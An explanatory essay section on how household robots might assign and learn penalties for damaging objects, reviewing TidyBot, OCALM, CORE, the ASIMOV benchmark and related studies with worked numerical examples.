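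A robot that asks only when it is uncertain will not ask about the heirloom urn, because it correctly recognizes an urn and applies the usual penalty of 5. A designer could add a small chance that any old object is an heirloom. But if one urn in 50 should carry a penalty of 60, the expected penalty rises only from 5 to 6.1, which would justify one extra step of detour. It seems more practical for the owner to walk through the house once and point out the things she could not replace. No published study seems to have tested penalties that depend on ownership or sentimental value.

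The robot also has to recognize the urn later. Suppose the owner buys a second urn that looks the same, and a guest moves both. If the robot can't tell which is which, the expected cost of harming either one is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 5 = 32.5, so it should be careful with both until it can ask.

### The paint-stained cloth

An individual object's history can also determine the harm a robot does with it. In a thought experiment by Tsai and colleagues, a robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth and starts rinsing the cloth but is interrupted. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-colored chair. The cloth is folded, so it looks the same as a clean cloth of the same kind, whether or not any paint is left.

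A cost function that receives only the current image has to assign both cloths the same cost, however well it recognizes cloths and estimates their material. A penalty on all cloths would stop the robot from cleaning anything. The rule can still be general, since a cloth with paint on it should not touch any light fabric. But the robot can't tell from the category that this particular cloth has paint on it, so it has to keep a record of that fact and attach it to the right cloth.

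The urn's extra penalty can stay in place indefinitely, but the restriction on the cloth should end when the paint is gone. Tsai and colleagues argue that a task record marked "cleaned" is not enough, because starting or finishing the rinse does not prove that it worked. They propose a safety memory that stores each restriction with the object it concerns, the evidence for it and the evidence needed to lift it. The restriction stays in force when the task changes. If the evidence for lifting it is missing, the robot can inspect the cloth, wash it again, ask someone or take a cloth it knows to be clean.

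This is stricter than minimizing expected cost. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that paint remains on the cloth, ruining the chair would cost 40, and fetching a fresh cloth costs 2. Using the doubtful cloth has an expected cost of 12, so the robot would fetch another under either approach. But if the robot has put the cloth in a drawer with nine others that look the same, each has only a 3 percent chance of carrying paint, for an expected cost of 1.2. A robot that minimizes expected cost would take one at random. A strict version of the safety memory would keep it from using any of the ten until it had checked them. I prefer the strict version when checking takes as little effort as unfolding a cloth, but it could leave the robot unable to do much in a house with many objects it hasn't been able to check.

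Tsai and colleagues propose testing this with washable paint and replaceable white fabric. Experimenters would keep the final scene the same but vary whether the earlier cleaning was verified, interrupted or only recorded as complete. They would measure how much paint was left on the cloth and how much reached the fabric. They would also move the cloth, change the task in between and put similar cloths nearby, to see whether the restriction stayed with the right cloth. Nobody has reported results yet.

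## Taking categories and rules from pretrained models

A robot can learn that goblets shatter from a pretrained model, without breaking one. People have often written about broken glass, and models trained on large amounts of text and captioned pictures have picked up much of that knowledge. A designer can use a pretrained vision model to name the objects in a room, and a language model to turn a few of the owner's examples into a rule about kinds of object. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, describes language as a compact way to bring common-sense properties, procedures and safety rules into a robot's control system.

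The semantic safety filter described earlier takes its rules from a language model without input from the owner. Other systems start with the owner's examples.

### From a few examples to a rule

In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that picks up objects from the floor and puts them where a particular person wants them. The person gives a few examples in text: a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The system writes these as lines of a short computer program and has a language model complete a comment that summarizes them. Here, the summary is that light-colored clothes go in the drawer and dark-colored clothes go in the closet.

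In a second request, the language model receives that summary, a list of new objects and the possible places. The model assigns black socks to the closet and a beige shirt to the drawer. The second request doesn't include the person's original examples, so anything missing from the summary is lost.

In response to a third request, the language model extracts the kinds of object in the summary, here light-colored and dark-colored clothing. These become the labels for CLIP, the network that represents pictures and words in the same space. The robot finds the nearest object with an overhead camera, drives up to it and takes a close-up, and CLIP picks the label that fits best. The rule then determines where the object goes. In the same way, the language model summarizes examples into another rule, which determines whether the robot sets the object down or tosses it.

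CLIP is much more accurate with a short list of broad labels. On 222 close-ups from the robot's trials, its accuracy was 95.5 percent when the labels were the two to five kinds in a summary, 70.7 percent when they were the names of all the objects in the scenario, and 52.3 percent when they were the object names from every scenario.

Broad categories reduce misassignment but increase within-category spread, the two parts of the error described earlier. The spread is harmless if the owner wants every shirt in the same drawer. For penalties, a label such as "container" would be easy to recognize but would give the ceramic and plastic vases the same penalty weight.

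### How well the rules carried over

Wu and colleagues tested the rules on 96 text scenarios, each with two to five places to put objects. For each place, the language model received two example objects and had to place two new ones. It put 91.2 percent of the new objects in the right place.

The researchers compared this with four other methods. One gave the language model the examples without the summary. The other three put each new object with the most similar example, measuring similarity by CLIP's text vectors, vectors from the language network RoBERTa, or distance in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of related words.

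The scenarios also differed in how the person sorted things. She might sort by category (clothes or toys), by attribute (plastic or metal) or by function (winter or summer clothes). She might also separate a subcategory, such as shirts, from other clothes, or put several categories in one place. A scenario could fit more than one of these descriptions.

| Method (percent of new objects placed correctly) | All | Category | Attribute | Function | Subcategory | Several categories |
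|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 91.2 | 91.0 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 90.1 | 93.5 |
| CLIP similarity | 83.7 | 84.6 | 79.8 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 87.9 |
| Examples without a summary | 78.5 | 80.1 | 72.7 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 81.5 |
| RoBERTa similarity | 77.8 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 87.5 |
| WordNet similarity | 67.5 | 69.1 | 59.8 | 61.4 | 71.3 | 74.1 |

A fixed measure of similarity does not adapt to the person. A white sock is like a black sock in type and like a white shirt in color, and the person's examples show which likeness matters to her. The summary states that preference in words. Accuracy was 97.5 percent when people wrote the summaries, about six points higher than when the language model wrote them.

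The summaries worked least well for sorting by attribute, at 85.6 percent. This kind of sorting is also the closest to a rule about breakage, which has to separate ceramic from plastic rather than vases from cups. The text benchmark is easier in one respect, because the language model is given the objects' names and doesn't have to recognize them. The PhysObjects experiments showed that judging fragility from a photograph is a separate problem.

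In real rooms, the robot put away 85.0 percent of objects correctly across eight scenarios, each with ten new objects and repeated three times. The overhead camera located 92.5 percent of the objects, CLIP classified 95.5 percent of those correctly, and the robot completed the movement for 96.2 percent. Multiplying the three rates gives the overall 85.0 percent. The language model chose the right place and the right way of handling for every kind that CLIP output, so all the failures came from perception and movement.

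In these tests, a "new" object is one absent from the person's examples. The language model's training data probably described most of these objects, so the results show that a person's preference can carry over to objects covered in that data. They provide little evidence about objects that the training data didn't cover.

### When the rule is a penalty

Suppose the owner gives examples of which objects need care, instead of where objects go. She minds if a ceramic vase or a glass bowl breaks, but doesn't mind if a plastic cup or a cushion falls. A language model might summarize this as "be careful with glass and ceramic, but not with plastic or fabric". If the vision model recognized the materials, the crystal goblet would then get a penalty before anyone had broken one, and the plastic vase would get none. Wu and colleagues did not test rules of this kind.

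The most common failure in the summaries, where the language model listed the example objects instead of naming a kind, would be more serious in a penalty rule. A summary that mentions only a yellow shirt and a purple shirt doesn't say where a beige one goes, but the model still has to choose a place and will sometimes choose correctly. If a penalty rule lists only "blue ceramic vases", the green vase and the goblet get a penalty of 0, and nothing prompts the robot to ask about them.

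Older language models produced such lists more often. One of them placed 84.1 percent of the example objects correctly but only 75.7 percent of the new ones, while the best model scored 91.8 and 91.2 percent. A designer could detect a narrow rule by withholding one of the owner's examples and checking whether a summary of the others covers it. All the models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones probably write better summaries.

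Mistakes also have different consequences, because an owner can move a shirt she finds in the wrong drawer but can't undo the damage to a broken vase. If a penalty rule missed 8.8 percent of the breakable objects in a home, the error rate from the text benchmark, four or five out of 50 would have no protection. The same objects would stay unprotected until somebody corrected the rule, and the owner might not discover the gap until one of them broke.

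TidyBot's choice between setting an object down and tossing it already has some of this asymmetry. If the rule is to toss soft toys and CLIP labels a glass ornament as one, the robot can break the ornament because of a single wrong label. A cautious design would have the robot toss an object only when its label is nearly certain to be right, and set everything else down.

### A penalty written as a program

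A language model can also write the cost function itself. In *OCALM*, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues gave a language model a description of a video game and definitions of its object classes, including their positions, sizes and colors. They first asked it for functions that test relations, such as whether two objects have collided. They then asked for a reward program that used those functions, and for a version with all rewards between −1 and 1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained an agent on this reward, without access to the game's real score.

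The program for Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, gives a reward of 1 for reaching the top and a smaller reward for progress. It subtracts 1 if the chicken touches a car. It checks every car on the screen, so the same rule covers any number of cars, as in the weighted sum.

However, the code stops at the first collision, and its last step raises any total below −1 to −1. In a household version, either line would make breaking five vases no worse than breaking one. Because the rule is readable code, a programmer could quickly find and remove both lines, while the same flaw inside a neural network might show up only after extensive testing.

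Readable code can still be wrong. A simpler version of the method left out the requests for relations and rescaling. Its program for Freeway failed to identify the player's chicken, and the agent didn't learn the game. The program from the full version treated the leftmost chicken as the player's, which worked.

Agents trained with the full method did about as well in *Freeway* and *Seaquest* as agents trained on the real score. In *Pong* they improved but remained behind. The researchers tested only four games. The game software supplied every object with its correct class, so the tests included no missed or mislabeled objects.

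Kaufmann and colleagues also note that the language model may lack information it needs to balance the parts of the reward, such as how often an event happens. The weights in a penalty program for a home would have a similar problem. A language model may correctly rank a vase as more fragile than a cushion, but weights of 8 for plates and 10 for vases would be guesses until the owner corrected them.

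### Letting examples set how broad a kind is

Category names can be too coarse or missing. In *Deep Object-Centric Representations for Generalizable Robot Learning*, Devin, Abbeel and colleagues (2017) describe a standard object detector that did not distinguish mugs from cups, labeled a dustpan as a spoon, and had no label for limes. They therefore used a pretrained network's internal features instead of its labels, and used demonstrations to determine which objects counted as the same kind.

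Their system first uses a pretrained network to propose boxes that may contain objects. For each box *o*, an image classifier supplies a vector *f(o)* of 256 numbers, which the system scales to length 1. A second vector, *w*, represents the kind of object that matters for the task. The share of attention that goes to a box is

*p(o)* = exp(*w* · *f(o)*) / Σ exp(*w* · *f(o′)*),

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the sum runs over all the boxes.

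To learn *w*, the system averages the positions of the boxes, weighted by their shares, and uses the result to predict the arm's next movement in a demonstration. If the person is pouring into a mug, the mug's position predicts the movement better than any other, so training shifts *w* toward the mug's features. After training, the system keeps *w* fixed and uses only the box with the largest share.

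Suppose the vectors have two numbers, one for how mug-like an object is and one for how brown. The brown mug in the demonstrations is (0.6, 0.8), and the only other box holds a brown table leg at (0, 1). If training produces *w* = (4, 0), the mug gets 92 percent of the attention. When a pink mug at (1, 0) is added to the scene, it gets 82 percent and the brown one 17 percent. The pink mug gets more because its mug-likeness number is higher, and *w* gives brownness no weight.

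The person can correct this by demonstrating with the pink mug in view but pouring into the brown one. The pink mug's position then does not predict the movement, and training makes *w* more sensitive to brownness. If *w* becomes (4, 4), the brown mug gets 71 percent and the pink one 14 percent.

The real robot behaved similarly. It learned to pour into a single brown mug, and the same policy then worked with mugs of other colors. A policy that learned directly from pixels worked with another brown mug but did not respond to mugs of other colors. With four mugs in view, the robot with the learned attention poured into the pink one, although it had trained on the brown one.

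With six more demonstrations that used the pink mug as a distractor, the robot chose the brown mug every time, up from half the time. It also ignored a black-and-white mug, even though the pink mug was the only distractor in those demonstrations.

More varied demonstrations instead broadened the set of objects a vector responded to. A vector trained on sweeping up an orange responded only to oranges. After a few demonstrations with lemons and limes, it responded to those too, but still not to an apple, an apricot or a purple cup. It also responded to orange and green cups, perhaps because their round bases resembled fruit.

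For a penalty, this would let the owner directly control how broad the protected kind is. She could widen it from blue vases to other breakable things by adding a glass bowl. Nothing would have to break, because Devin and colleagues found that a single picture of the right object could provide a starting value for *w*.

Narrowing a kind is riskier than widening it. If a widened kind includes some plastic cups, the robot makes a few needless detours. But if the owner indicates that a plastic vase doesn't matter, ceramic vases that resemble it could also lose their protection, much as the black-and-white mug was excluded along with the pink one. A robot should therefore ask for confirmation before it extends an exception to other objects.

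The formula would also need to change. Its shares add up to 1, which suits a robot that has to pick one mug. But five identical vases on a shelf would each get a share of at most 0.2, so a penalty proportional to that share would protect each one less than a vase standing alone. Giving each object a separate score between 0 and 1 would avoid this.

### Writing rules from what the camera sees

The rules discussed so far come from examples or a task description, which may not cover the hazard in front of the robot. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* presents CORE, a navigation system in which a vision-language model writes new rules as the robot moves. The model receives the camera image and only general guidance, such as to follow social norms. It might mark the floor as safe to travel on and the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe.

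SAM 3 outlines the objects that these rules mention, and a depth camera places the safe and unsafe regions on a map of 20-centimeter squares. Each square collects observations over time. CORE estimates the probability that it is safe as

*n*_safe / (*n*_safe + *n*_unsafe),

and treats the square as safe if this is at least 0.5. A filter like that of Brunke and colleagues then keeps the robot inside the safe area.

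The threshold doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. A square with 12 safe observations and 8 unsafe ones passes, with an estimate of 0.6. If that estimate were accurate and entering an unsafe square cost 10, the expected cost would be 4, which would justify a detour of up to four steps. In a home, the threshold would need to be higher around fragile objects.

CORE succeeded in 95.0 percent of 60 simulated runs in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half the runs the controller steered toward a hazard, and CORE prevented harm in 93.3 percent of those. When a language model wrote the rules before the robot set out, the figure was 16.6 percent, and when the researchers supplied correct rules, it was 96.6 percent. The gap between rules written in advance and rules written during the run suggests that general knowledge is of limited use until a system applies it to the actual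 scene.

On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. In one of the four failures, the model wrote an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system put a boundary in the wrong place or misidentified something.

Speed is another limit. The model took 4.1 seconds on average to produce its rules, and a robot moving at half a meter per second would travel about two meters in that time. Some of the simulated failures happened because the model produced the right rule too late. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds, but on 100 test images it correctly identified unsafe regions 67 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the larger model.

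CORE also comes with a mathematical guarantee that at least 90 percent of trajectories will be safe, if the estimate of how often the model detects hazards is right. That may be acceptable for a laboratory test, but a household robot makes many trips a day and could still make unsafe ones regularly. Most of the hazards in the tests, such as traffic cones and warning signs, had a widely understood meaning. Household objects that need care, such as a grandmother's urn, usually have no such markers around them.

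### What models know about physical harm

The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models agree with people about which actions are undesirable. To build it, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A vision-language model proposed a dangerous addition to each, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. The vision-language model then wrote instructions with good and bad outcomes, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. The researchers generated more questions from hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas, and collected human judgments for comparison.

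Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6 percent of the time without any written rules and 87.7 percent of the time with the best list of generated rules, although the two figures come from slightly different questions. The generated rules came entirely from the edited photographs, but they also improved answers about the injury reports, where a list of six rules raised agreement from 89.7 to 94.7 percent. This suggests that rules a model derives from one set of situations can carry over to others.

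Detailed rules helped most when the researchers told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad while still obeying its rules. Agreement was then 80.9 percent with the best list and 33.6 percent without one. A brief instruction to act like a good person worked well under normal conditions but much worse under this reversal, because it relied on the model's own sense of "good". But the best list was about 300,000 characters long, which would be slow for a robot to process and hard for an owner to check.

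Sermanet and colleagues also had a language model look for cases where a rule gives the wrong result and amend the rule to cover them. Five rounds of this raised one list's score, averaged over the normal and reversed conditions, from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. The same procedure might fix a penalty rule that is too narrow, such as one about vases, if the model identifies goblets as a case the rule misses. The model can't find exceptions that depend on facts only the owner knows.

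Broad rules also caused mistakes. In a live demonstration, the system flagged cutting a banana as a violation of its rules protecting fragile items, and cutting an egg as a violation of its rules protecting living things. Sermanet and colleagues regard the egg case as a moral question on which people disagree. Both categories may be correct, but the penalties attached to them don't match what most cooks want.

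In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on a second version of the benchmark. Given a text description of a scene, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3 percent of the time on average. With video, accuracy was 40 points lower for GPT-5, 27 points lower for Claude and modestly lower for Gemini.

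Penalty rules are probably hardest to apply when a model must follow explicit limits on objects in images. Jindal and colleagues gave models 164 generated images, each with a rule about what a robot may handle, and asked them to point to the objects the robot could safely use. Some rules concerned fragility, which the models had to judge from appearance. Depending on the model, 38.6 to 75 percent of answers included at least one forbidden object. The results show a large gap between knowing that glass breaks and applying a rule to the glass in a picture, though models released after those tested, which date from 2025, may do better.

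Training on 200 more examples gave a robotics model the lowest violation rate of all the models tested. The training taught it to list every object in the image and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. This procedure resembles computing a cost object by object, but the study didn't isolate how much it contributed to the lower violation rate.

Penalties can also be applied during training instead of checked afterward. SafeVLA does this with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions directly into movements. It uses reinforcement learning to train the model to do its tasks while keeping a predefined safety cost within a limit. Tsai and colleagues caution that the evidence for policies trained under such costs is tied to the chosen objective, the training experience and the test conditions. If the training cost never covered goblets, good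 results on vases wouldn't show that the policy protects goblets.

### Borrowed categories and one owner's values

Pretrained models provide categories that people already use, while clustering by color or shape often doesn't. They can also supply a reasonable penalty for a goblet on the robot's first day, written in words the owner can read and change.

The weakness is that these categories and rules reflect what is usual, which can be far from what a particular person wants. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a language model that placed objects by common sense, without the person's examples, was right only 45.6 percent of the time, half its accuracy with the examples. People probably differ more about where shirts belong than about whether vases should break, so the gap may be smaller for penalties. But it would still be large for the urn, or for a chipped mug that the owner would be glad to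 be rid of.

One way to combine the two sources is to count the model's suggestion as a certain number of complaints:

*w* = (*n*₀*w*₀ + Σ *c*ᵢ) / (*n*₀ + *n*),

where *w*₀ is the suggested penalty, *n*₀ is the number of complaints it counts for, and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the penalties the owner has actually given. Suppose the model suggests 8 for vases and the suggestion counts as two complaints. After three penalties of 10, the weight is (16 + 30)/5 = 9.2. If the model also suggests 8 for goblets and nobody has mentioned them, their weight stays at 8. If it suggests 8 for old mugs and the owner says four times that she doesn't mind losing one, the weight falls to about 2.7. Had the suggestion counted as 20 complaints, it would still be 6.7 and the robot would seem not to listen.

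This formula assigns weights by kind, so the urn still needs its own extra amount. It also depends on the vision model's labels. If that model labels the goblet a plastic cup, the goblet gets the weight for plastic cups, even if the language model has accurate information about crystal. An owner's complaint about a "broken cup" would then be applied to the wrong kind as well.

A mistake in a pretrained model also affects more homes than a mistake made by a robot that learns at home. If thousands of robots use the same vision model and it misclassifies a popular design of wine glass as plastic, they will all leave that glass unprotected. But the manufacturer could correct the error for every home after the first few reports, while robots that each learned their own categories would have to be corrected one at a time.
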